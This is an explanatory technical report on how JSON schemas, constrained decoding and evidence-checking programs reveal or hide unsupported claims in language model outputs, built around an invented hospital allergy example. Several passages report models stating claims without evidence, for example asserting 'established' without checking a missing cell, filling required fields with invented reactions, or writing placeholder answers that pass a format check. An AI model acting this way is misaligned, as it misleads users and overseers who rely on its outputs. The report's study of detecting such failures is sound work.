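# Constrained output formats and typed interfaces for detecting unsupported claims in language model outputs

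## What a required format can reveal about a claim

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process requires it to have evidence for what it writes. It can state a dosage, a date or a court ruling that appears in none of the documents it was given. To help catch such claims, developers can use a constrained output format, which requires the model to put its answer, and often the evidence for it, in set fields. A program then checks each answer before anyone relies on it. When the answer goes straight into other software that accepts only certain values in certain places, engineers call the arrangement a typed interface.

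Most constrained output formats exist because software can't reliably extract a number from a paragraph. Whether they also catch unsupported claims depends on what information the format requires and how the program uses it.

Take an invented case. A hospital's assistant, which runs on a language model, reads a patient's record of 40 numbered notes. It must report any drug allergy and give the number of the note that supports the report. A good answer looks like this:

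`{"allergy": "penicillin", "note": 12}`

Note 12 is a clinic letter that records a penicillin allergy after the patient came out in a rash.

### Schemas, types and claims

The answer is in JSON, a common notation for data as named fields with values. A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields an output must have and which values each may take. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines JSON Schemas as documents that "describe and constrain other JSON documents". The assistant's schema might require both fields, forbid any others, and demand text in the first and a whole number in the second. Text and whole number are types, which are rules a program can check about which values or expressions may appear in a given place. Some systems apply the schema as the model writes, by blocking every token that would break it (constrained decoding). Others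 check the answer once it is finished.

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) describes its subject as structural validation, and the term fits even when a schema contains a good deal of domain knowledge. The validator in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) checks clinical outputs for missing fields, wrong types, malformed medical codes, and values outside a permitted list or numeric range, and returns the errors to the model for at most three rounds of repair. A range rule of this kind would catch a body temperature of 370 degrees but not one of 38.2 degrees copied from the wrong patient.

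A claim is one statement in an output that could be true or false. The assistant's short answer makes two claims, that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that note 12 shows it. An answer in ordinary prose could easily have left out the second claim. Much of the format's value comes from requiring the model to state that claim where a program can find it. The checker is the program, or second model, that accepts or rejects a claim.

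A required format can also cause unsupported claims. If the schema requires the name of a drug the patient is allergic to and the record mentions no allergy, the model can't produce a valid output without inventing one. A sensible schema therefore includes an abstention value that the model can enter instead. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) uses a prompt for hospital discharge summaries that instructs the model to find the relevant text first, fill each field only from that text, and otherwise enter "not_documented" or null.

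### Four questions about one answer

An answer that claims a penicillin allergy can be checked in four steps. The first is whether the answer is well-formed and includes a note number. The second is whether a note with that number exists. The third is whether that note supports the claim by recording a penicillin allergy. The fourth is whether the claim is true. An answer can pass any number of these checks and fail the next.

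Suppose the assistant returns the allergy and leaves out the note. The schema check rejects that without any knowledge of medicine or of the patient. Suppose instead it returns note 57. The schema check accepts, because 57 is a whole number, and only a program with access to the record can discover that the notes stop at 40. (A developer could write a fresh schema for each patient that permits only the numbers 1 to 40. The test of existence then becomes a test of form, which is a good trick where the list of permitted references is short.)

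Suppose the model returns note 31, in which a physiotherapist describes the patient's knee. The answer passes because the note exists, and the error will go undetected until the note's contents are checked. Searching the note for the word "penicillin" would catch this error, but a note that reads "tolerated penicillin well" would pass the same search.

Support therefore has to mean more than matching words. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement *s* attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The claim that he was 25 years old at the release passes the test, though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. The claim that the patient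 is allergic to penicillin fails, because an ordinary hearer would not affirm "According to note 31, the patient is allergic to penicillin".

The test does not specify which evidence counts. In this report, a claim is supported if the evidence available to the model is enough to establish it, whether or not that evidence is correct. The answer that cites the knee note therefore contains a supported claim with a bad citation, because note 12 was available to the model. Conversely, suppose note 38 records that an allergy clinic later tested the patient and found no allergy. Note 12 still passes the "according to" test, so a checker that opens only the cited note will accept the claim, although the record as a whole no longer supports it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical failure, in which a clinical tool reports 95% support for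 a recommendation while the drug label it retrieved contradicts one of the recommendation's claims.

Model output can satisfy a required format and still contain claims the source doesn't support. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models fill in JSON schemas from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. In one of the paper's examples, a list of occupations included "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". The entry was valid JSON and had the correct type. The gap between the two percentages overstates how much of the output was unsupported, because exact matching gives no credit for near equivalents such as "United States" for "American". The authors' company has its own model in the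 ranking.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 synthetic clinical questions to fourteen models. The models had to attach to each claim a reference to a section of a medical guideline and a quotation copied from that section. A program confirmed that 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims carried a quotation that appeared in the cited section, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. A language model judged support, so the support figures are less certain than the text-match figures. Nearly all of Opus 5's claims had at least partial support, and when the researchers searched the sections it had read for better quotations, its share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. This suggests that Opus 5 mostly quoted too little and only occasionally made things up.

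A claim that matches the record can still be false, and allergy records are often wrong. According to *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom*, 90% of patients with a penicillin allergy on their record are found not to be allergic when specialists assess them, and England alone probably has more than 3.5 million adults with a wrong label. *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy*, a study of 249 patients with recorded allergies to penicillin and related antibiotics, reports a lower share, 74.7%. Doctors and patients mistake side effects or a viral rash for an allergic reaction, as *Patients' acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care* explains, and old records are often too incomplete to show whether the allergy was real. Note 12 may therefore well be wrong, but the assistant that cites it has still worked as intended, and a checker that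 uses only the record cannot detect the error. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the truth of the source from their test and leave source quality to a separate check.

An unsupported claim can be true by luck, so establishing that a claim is true does not settle the other three questions. Suppose the record doesn't mention allergies, the assistant writes "penicillin" because it is a common entry in that field, and the patient is in fact allergic. Philosophers have long refused to call this knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the case of William, who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates makes the same point about a jury that a lawyer has talked into a true verdict. Anyone who graded the assistant on truth alone would mark the lucky answer correct and would not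 learn that the assistant fills in fields by guessing.

Even a claim with sound support can be true by luck. Suppose the doctor who wrote note 12 mistook a viral rash for an allergic reaction to penicillin, but the patient happens to be allergic to penicillin anyway. The claim is then true and supported, but its truth has nothing to do with its support. Philosophers call these Gettier cases.

### Why checking can cost less than producing

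The assistant had to read up to 40 notes to find the allergy, but someone can check its answer by opening one. This difference in effort makes it reasonable to demand evidence from an untrusted producer. The classic statement of this idea is Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which builds on experiments from Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996).

The problem was how to let an operating system safely run a stranger's program inside its kernel, the core that has access to everything. The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. For a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application needs, the policy might permit only reading the packet and writing to one small scratch area. A fixed procedure then works backwards through the filter's instructions and collects a condition for each memory access, such as "this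 address must be readable". Together, the conditions form a single logical formula, and if it holds, the program cannot break the policy. The program's producer must prove the formula and send the proof with the code. The kernel derives the formula again from the code it receives and checks that the proof proves that formula. If someone altered the code on the way, the formula will usually have changed and the proof will no longer match it. Altered code can pass the check only if it still obeys the policy.

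When it needed no human help, Necula and Lee's prover took about 5 to 10 seconds per filter. The kernel's check took 1 to 3 milliseconds and ran on about five pages of C code. The exact ratio means little, because the filters were only 8 to 47 instructions long and a programmer sometimes had to teach the prover a fact of arithmetic. Necula offers the general principle as an intuition: "proof checking is believed to be much easier than proof generation". The checker is also related to a schema, since Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation in which every well-typed proof is valid, so checking a proof means checking types. Proof assistants such as Lean use the same principle to verify mathematics.

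The kernel has to trust its own proof checker, the procedure that derives the formula, and the policy, but not the stranger or the stranger's prover. The components it has to trust make up the trusted base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its verdicts to be right. *ProofSketcher* (2026), which combines a language model with a proof checker, adopts the same design and keeps the trusted base small. A checker is sound if it accepts only what meets its stated condition, but that condition may be much weaker than what the user cares about. For example, a packet filter can obey the memory policy and still discard the wrong packets.

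The packet filter's proof establishes its formula, but a note number in the patient record only shows the checker where to look. This difference matters for most of what language models write. Someone or something must still read the note and judge what it means, so both the reader and the record become part of the trusted base. Koomullil, who applies proof-carrying code to systems around language models, states that the formal checks hold only if, among other things, a model has correctly split the answer into claims and correctly judged how the evidence bears on each. Koomullil claims only that a stated specification holds given those inputs, and does not attempt to verify outputs against the world.

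The checker also saves no reading when the claim is that something is absent from the record. If the assistant reports that the record mentions no allergy, the checker has to read all 40 notes, because no single note can confirm that.

### Measuring a checker

Suppose the hospital adds a second model that opens each cited note and checks whether it supports the claim. The model sometimes returns no verdict, for example when a scan is illegible. A clinician independently reviews 200 of the assistant's claims and decides which are supported. The counts are invented.

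| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 120 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 35 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 50 | 20 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts, 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, 120 of 130, or 92%. Recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, 120 of 150, or 80%. Coverage is the share of all claims on which the checker reaches a verdict, 180 of 200, or 90%.

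A checker's precision looks better when the model it checks makes few unsupported claims. If this checker were used on a worse model, half of whose claims lack support, and still accepted 80% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, its precision would drop to 80%.

An error rate depends on which cases its denominator includes. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four models on 300 synthetic restaurant orders, some of which a careful system must refuse, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. With the schema enforced, the small model Gemma-2-2B wrongly accepted 41.7% of the 300 orders. All of these errors were in five of the ten order categories. Those five contain 150 orders, so the error rate within them was about 83%.

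A schema used as the only check can miss every wrong answer. All 300 answers from Li's strongest model satisfied the schema, but 81.3% were right by Li's strict standard. The schema check therefore accepted all 56 wrong orders, giving it a false acceptance rate of 100%, the same as a program that accepts every input.

The hospital decides how to treat the 20 claims without a verdict. A fail-closed system treats every claim that has not passed the check as unverified, so staff would see 130 verified claims and 70 unverified ones. A system that lets through whatever the checker did not reject would pass 15 unsupported claims instead of 10, raising the false acceptance rate from 20% to 30%. Li recommends failing closed for orders. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) recommends the same for statistics in a model's answers, where a number is marked "verified" only if it matches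 a database entry under a declared rule. Solatorio also proves that a stricter rule can only shrink the set of verified numbers, and notes that fewer correct numbers get the mark as a result.

Taken to its extreme, that trade produces a checker that accepts nothing. This checker is sound, with a false acceptance rate of zero on the 200 claims above. Its coverage is 100% because a rejection counts as a verdict, and its precision is undefined because it accepts no claims. Only its recall, 0 of 150, shows the problem.

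## JSON schemas enforced while the model writes

A schema check on a finished answer sometimes catches an unsupported claim by accident. For example, a model that has found no allergy in a record may write "No allergy is mentioned" where the schema requires JSON. The program rejects the answer, so someone looks at it or the system asks again. Constrained decoding rules this out because it prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* describes the work of .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding tool Outlines, and gives the aim as making invalid outputs "impossible rather than merely detectable". This helps software that needs JSON, but it may make unsupported claims harder to detect, since an answer that would have visibly failed the check may now match the schema.

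### From schema to mask

Before the model writes anything, the software turns the schema into a finite automaton or a grammar. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a rule that gives the states reachable from each state on each symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if its symbols can lead from the starting state to an accepting one. In the allergy example, once the model has written `"note": `, the automaton is in a state where it can read a digit but not a letter. After the digit 1, it can read another digit or the closing brace.

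Outlines enforces the schema with a finite automaton. Other tools, such as XGrammar, use a context-free grammar to handle brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which a finite automaton can't track.

A single token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a space, so the software has to work out which whole tokens the automaton can read from each state. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, do much of this in advance by analysing the vocabulary and the grammar's basic symbols together. The delay is now modest. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average.

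At each generation step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero (masking) and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one (renormalization). The system then picks one of the remaining tokens, and the automaton moves to its next state.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

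If the model gives each token *v* probability *p*(*v*), and the permitted tokens have total probability *Z*, then after masking each permitted token has probability *q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*)/*Z*.

Suppose the record mentions no allergy, and the model has reached the note field. It gives "unknown" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over various whole numbers. If the schema allows only whole numbers, *Z* is 0.1 and every number becomes ten times as likely, so the probability of note 12 rises from 0.04 to 0.4. The finished answer doesn't show that the model had given "unknown" a probability of 0.9.

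Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over tokens drawn from *q*. For every permitted token *q*/*p* is 1/*Z*, so the sum over permitted tokens collapses:

D(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(1/*Z*) = −log *Z*

With *Z* at 0.1 the divergence is about 2.3 in natural-log units. With *Z* at 0.99 it is about 0.01.

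Renormalizing stays as close to the model's distribution *p* as the mask allows at that step. Le (2026) shows this in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*. For any distribution *r* that uses only permitted tokens, the divergence from *p* is D(*r*‖*q*) − log *Z*, where *q* is the renormalized distribution. Since D(*r*‖*q*) can't be negative, the divergence is smallest when *r* = *q*. The problem in the example therefore comes from the schema's lack of an abstention value, and renormalizing differently would not have helped.

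A low *Z* at the start of a value suggests that the model would otherwise have written something the schema forbids, and a system could log it as a warning. Reddy and colleagues add up log *Z* over each output, but they use the total to choose between several candidate answers. The total would be a poor warning of unsupported claims because much of it comes from punctuation. For example, a model about to write "The answer is 14" assigns very little probability to an opening brace, even if it assigns a high probability to 14 as the answer.

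### One token at a time

The same algebra works for whole outputs. If the model gives valid outputs a combined probability of *V*, conditioning on validity divides the probability of each valid output by *V*, and the divergence is −log *V*. Constrained decoding differs from this conditioning because the mask at each step depends only on whether some valid ending exists, not on how likely that ending is.

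In an invented example, a schema limits the allergy field to "penicillin", "novobiocin" (an antibiotic) and "unknown", and the record mentions no allergy. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the opening token "no", as the start of "no known allergies", and 0.1 to "unknown". The mask allows "no" because "novobiocin" also starts with it. After "no", the model assigns only 0.01 to the rest of "novobiocin", but the mask blocks everything else, so renormalization raises that probability to 1. The assistant therefore reports a novobiocin allergy 90% of the time, even though the schema allows "unknown".

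Conditioning on the whole output gives a very different result. The model's probability of writing "novobiocin" is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and its probability of writing "unknown" is 0.1. The total probability of valid outputs is 0.109, so "novobiocin" should appear about 8% of the time and "unknown" about 92%. The divergence from the original model is 2.2 for conditioning and 4.1 for masking.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for conditioning on a valid output. Let *h* be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, produces a valid output. The correct probability of the next token *v* is *p*(*v*) multiplied by *h* after *v* and divided by *h* before *v*. For "no", that is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or about 0.083. Masking in effect treats every *h* above zero as 1.

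The distortion can occur even when all valid strings are equally likely. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1. The model assigns these 17 strings equal probabilities, so each should appear one time in 17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time, and the grammar then allows only zeros, so 00000 makes up half of all outputs.

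Exact conditioning requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. Some researchers approximate it by sampling. *GrammarRL* instead keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with rewards for complete outputs.

These methods assume a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and masking each position separately can't guarantee valid form. Dang and Ermon point out that "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, so the mask allows a full stop in either position, but a model that puts one in both writes "..", which is invalid. Their method samples all positions together from the combinations the automaton accepts. On a test of function calls, it raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5%.

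### Valid answers that are wrong

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured how schema enforcement affects small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. The main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 synthetic problems, such as counting the balls left in a box or working out who holds a key after two swaps. Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that allowed only the answer. A second test used a 3-billion-parameter model. In a third, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries.

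| Test | JSON format | Valid | Right | Wrong but valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | Requested | 61.5% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| | Enforced | 100.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| 3B model | Requested | 82.6% | 39.0% | 43.6% |
| | Enforced | 98.9% | 23.7% | 75.2% |
| Calendar entries | Requested | 100.0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| | Enforced | 100.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The schema can also be judged as a check for wrong answers. In the main test, when Ray only requested JSON, 80.3% of all answers were wrong, and 49.5% were wrong but passed the schema check, a false acceptance rate of about 62%. When the schema was enforced, that rate rose to practically 100%. The check that enforcement disabled was crude, since it had also rejected more than a third of the right answers for malformed JSON.

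The calendar test is more informative, because the outputs were valid either way and the request contained every value the model needed. For a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model under enforcement produced an entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. The duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 wrong entries. These entries are unsupported claims because each attributes to the user a request the user did not make. Ray doesn't explain why the errors were concentrated in the duration field.

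One of the three small models, SmolLM2, answered more questions correctly with the schema enforced, because its unconstrained JSON was so poor. Its score also depended on which serving software Ray used.

Chavan found gains more generally. Five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters each attempted 14 tasks, most of which involved generating JSON, extracting data or calling functions. All outputs satisfied the schema when it was enforced, compared with 78.6% to 100%, depending on the model, when it was not. Content scores mostly rose too, with Llama-3.2-1B going from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1 under XGrammar and Qwen3-0.6B from 0.87 to 0.94.

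The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. Many of Chavan's models produced the right content but gave it the wrong type, such as a receipt price written as the text "4.98" where the schema required a number. A mask fixes that error completely, but it can't supply a missing step in arithmetic, and Ray's answer-only schema left no space to write one.

Two of Chavan's outputs show errors that the schema did not prevent. One task asked for a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one function call. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A schema requiring two calls would have made Qwen3-0.6B produce a second one, but perhaps with equally meaningless content. Chavan used only 14 hand-written tasks, so a single failure changes a model's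 score by up to seven points, and the individual examples are more informative than the averages.

### Field names as instructions

A language model writes a field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the context for the answer, whereas validation software uses the name only to find the value.

Le tested how much a field's name affects accuracy by giving seven open models maths problems and a schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field was named "steps" in one version and "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" in another. The rest of the enforced schema stayed the same. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the longer name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. Five of the seven models improved and two got worse, all by more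 than chance would explain. On the harder Math500 problems, the longer name had only two clear effects, both of them drops in accuracy.

In these runs, the prompt still called the field "steps" while the decoder forced the longer name, and this mismatch may explain part of the harm. When Le put the longer name in both places, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%, its best score. But Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse with the longer name in both places than in neither. The effect can also depend on how the system picks tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6 points on GSM8K from the longer name when it always took the most likely token, but lost 13 when it sampled at random.

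A hospital that renamed its "allergy" field "documented_allergy" might therefore get different answers from the same records. The new name could discourage the model from guessing, but Le's results on maths don't show that it would, so the developer would have to test it.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Whether a required format makes models reason worse has been in dispute since Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions can hinder reasoning, although they help with classification. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt. The company had an obvious commercial interest, but the criticisms were serious. According to Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the reply showed that for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reported losses came mostly from poor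 prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of an "AI parser". Castillo found the reply compelling but re-examined the question and still concluded that structured outputs can hurt performance.

In experiments from 2026, asking for a structured format lowered some models' scores but not others'. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. All six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, scored 1 to 7 points lower on average when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML. Most lost a little more when the decoder enforced the format. The request alone did not lower the average scores of three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano.

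GPT-5.4-nano also handled enforced JSON, but its maths accuracy fell by 59 points under enforced XML. It began writing placeholders in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," all of which would have passed a check of the XML.

Fan (2026) reports in *Capacity, Not Format* that asking for JSON made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard maths problems (88.7%, against 89.3% in free text), while GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because a long schema combined with a tight limit on output length cut off half of its answers, so the result contradicts Lee and colleagues less than it appears to. With four times the output limit, Haiku scored 84.0%, and with a short schema that had one field for reasoning, it did as well as in free text.

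The evidence on the largest models is weaker. On 133 competition problems, Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a gap that could be chance. The finding that Sonnet is unaffected is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. When Fan reran the longest-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, against 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems, which is possible but hard to verify from outside. Fan also did not test token-level enforcement of a schema.

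Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the prompt or the mask lowers scores more. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the prompt. In their open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse on Math500. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON schema, and 47.6% when the decoder enforced it. Across their six models, the mask lowered scores by 9 to 28 points beyond the prompt's effect.

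The most likely explanation is that the schemas differ in whether they let the model reason before answering. Lee and colleagues' schemas put a reasoning field before the answer. The schema that Reddy and colleagues use to illustrate their method has only an answer field, so a model constrained to it must answer immediately. Fan's results fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 56% in free text, 59% with a short JSON schema that included a reasoning field, and 17% with one that had only an answer field. Nobody has yet run the two teams' schemas on the same models, so this is still a guess, though a fairly safe one.

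All three studies found that it helps to let the model reason in free text first and produce the required format afterwards. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, then apply the mask while it generates the formatted output with the draft in its context. This raised GSM8K scores from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for two.

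Most of this evidence comes from maths and logic. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction. Copying an allergy out of a clinic letter needs little reasoning. Deciding whether note 38 overrides note 12 needs more, and a schema with room only for the drug's name leaves no space to write that reasoning out.

### What providers guarantee

Cohere's *structured outputs* documentation describes fairly typical guarantees. In JSON mode, the output "is guaranteed to be a valid JSON object", and in JSON Schema mode, the software forces the model to follow the developer's schema. Neither mode guarantees that the values are correct.

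Enforcing a schema guarantees valid JSON only if the model completes the object, because the mask can block a wrong token but can't make the model finish. Cohere warns developers to ask for JSON in the prompt as well, because otherwise the model may keep producing characters until it runs out of space. When Lee and colleagues enforced a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, the output was incoherent, so they dropped that combination from their experiments. Of the commercial services they tested, only OpenAI's could enforce any format other than JSON.

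Cohere's documentation also says that JSON mode does not work in RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) mode, in which the model answers from documents the system has looked up. This is the setting where a developer would most want a required field for the supporting passage.

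## Answers that must state whether the evidence settles the question

A schema can also require the model to report whether the evidence in its input settles the question. In the allergy example, this could be a status field that allows only "established" and "not_established". The status is itself a claim, and a program can sometimes show that it is unsupported without knowing the answer to the question.

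*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests this with small invented tables. Each table lists five candidates, and the model must name the one who qualifies, if exactly one does. In half of the tasks, a candidate qualifies by having YES in every required column. One cell in a rival's row reads NOT_SUPPLIED. The prompt defines this as unknown, not false, and allows the model one call to look up the cell. The model must then return either a name with the status "established" or null with the status "not_established".

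### Trying every value of the missing cell

In one of Bronder's tables only two candidates matter, because the other three fail anyway:

| Candidate | First column | `checksum_matches` | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | YES | YES | YES |
| Emma | YES | NOT_SUPPLIED | YES |

Qwen3-32B returned "Lucas" and "established" without making the call. It had written in its reasoning that a YES would make Emma a second qualifier, but it left her out because nothing confirmed the YES.

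To check the answer, a program fills the missing cell with each legal value in turn and works out the correct answer each time. If the cell is NO, Emma fails and the correct answer is "Lucas, established". If it is YES, both candidates qualify and the correct answer is "not_established". The correct answer depends on a value the model has not seen, so the claim about Lucas is unsupported. The program never uses the cell's true value, so its verdict is the same whether or not Lucas turns out to be the right answer.

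A missing cell in the table does not always matter. If Emma had a NO in the first column, she would fail whatever the missing value was, and the answer "Lucas, established" would be supported.

This gives a precise definition of support when the possible values are known. Let *A*(*v*) be the correct answer when the missing cell has the value *v*. A claim *c* is supported if *A*(*v*) = *c* for every legal *v*. Database theorists call such an answer a certain answer. Bronder's rule is a little weaker, since it flags an "established" claim only when *A* takes more than one value. If Emma failed whatever the missing value was and the model still named her, the rule would not flag the claim, though a program that had already computed *A* could easily check the claim against it.

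The same test works on the hospital record if someone can list the possibilities. Suppose note 12 records a penicillin allergy and note 38 mentions a later allergy test whose result is missing. A positive result would confirm the allergy and a negative one would rule it out, so the answer "penicillin, established" is unsupported while the result is missing.

With *k* missing cells and *v* possible values for each, the program has to try *v*^*k* combinations. Twenty missing yes-or-no cells give about a million, and twenty cells with three values each give about 3.5 billion. This growth doesn't affect Bronder's tables, which have only one missing cell. Some rules also let a program avoid trying every combination. In the table above, Lucas is established exactly when his row is all YES and every rival has at least one visible NO, which a program can check in a single pass however many cells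 are missing. A program can't try every possible value for a missing paragraph of free text, because there is no list of legal values.

The harder requirement is a program that can compute the correct answer from any complete table. Bronder could write one because the tasks follow fixed rules. For the hospital, someone would have to write down which findings override which. If the resulting program handled every record correctly, the model would be needed for little besides reading the notes.

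### What the models did with a missing value

Bronder ran 256 prompts twice on each of two models. Qwen3-32B looked up the missing cell in 469 of its 512 first responses, answered without looking in 39, and hit the output limit in four. Of the 39 answers given without looking, 33 (85%) were unsupported "established" claims, or 6.4% of Qwen's 512 responses. Gemma 4 31B looked up the cell all 512 times and made no unsupported claims. All of the tables had a decisive gap, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma looks because something is missing or always looks.

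For each of Qwen's 33 unsupported claims, Bronder restored the conversation to the point where Qwen had made the claim and supplied one of three lookup replies, which differed by a single character. Qwen retracted all 33 claims when the reply disqualified the original answer and kept all 33 when the reply supported it. Qwen also kept all 33 when the reply contained no value for the cell, so it continued to return "established" after a lookup that provided no evidence. Bronder changed the meanings of the reply codes between prompts, which rules out that Qwen had merely learned to retract when it saw a particular letter.

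In a separate test, a program made the lookup for the model whenever the rule flagged a claim. On 64 tables with a decisive gap, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. The 21 extra lookups corrected the 10 wrong answers and confirmed the 11 lucky ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to all 64, and supported answers rose from 43 to all 64. A checker with access to the true answers that rejected only wrong ones would have accepted 11 of the 21 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 52%.

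These results come from synthetic tables and two models run on one workstation. Bronder is an independent researcher working alone who used language models for much of the analysis and drafting, and the raw logs are not public. The rate of unsupported claims was 33% in the 64-table test but 6.4% in the larger one, so neither figure is a reliable guide to ordinary use. Gemma also ran with sampling settings meant for Qwen. The detection rule is more convincing than the rates because anyone can verify it by hand on a table like the one above.

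### Required fields with no abstention value

Bronder's models could always return "not_established", but many schemas have no such option. According to OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, developers need not worry that the model will omit a required field or give a value outside an enum, a fixed list of permitted values. When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, developers had to mark every field as required, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. A model that had no value for a field could not leave it out.

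The usual solution is a nullable field, which accepts null as well as its ordinary values, but it is easy to define incorrectly. An example from OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, gave a temperature unit the type "string or null" but an enum that listed only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, an enum admits only the values it lists, so a strict validator would reject null unless the enum also included it.

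Some prompts tell the model to enter a value even when it can't find one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to complete a required field they can't extract with the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first value in its enum. This makes the output predictable, which suits a benchmark. But if a hospital applied the same rule to a required allergy field with no default and "penicillin" first in its enum, the model would record a penicillin allergy for every patient with no recorded allergy.

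Models also fill such fields without being told to guess. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in JSON with an abstention value for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no abstention value. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction that could not be known from the post.

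| Model | Prose | JSON with abstention | JSON without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

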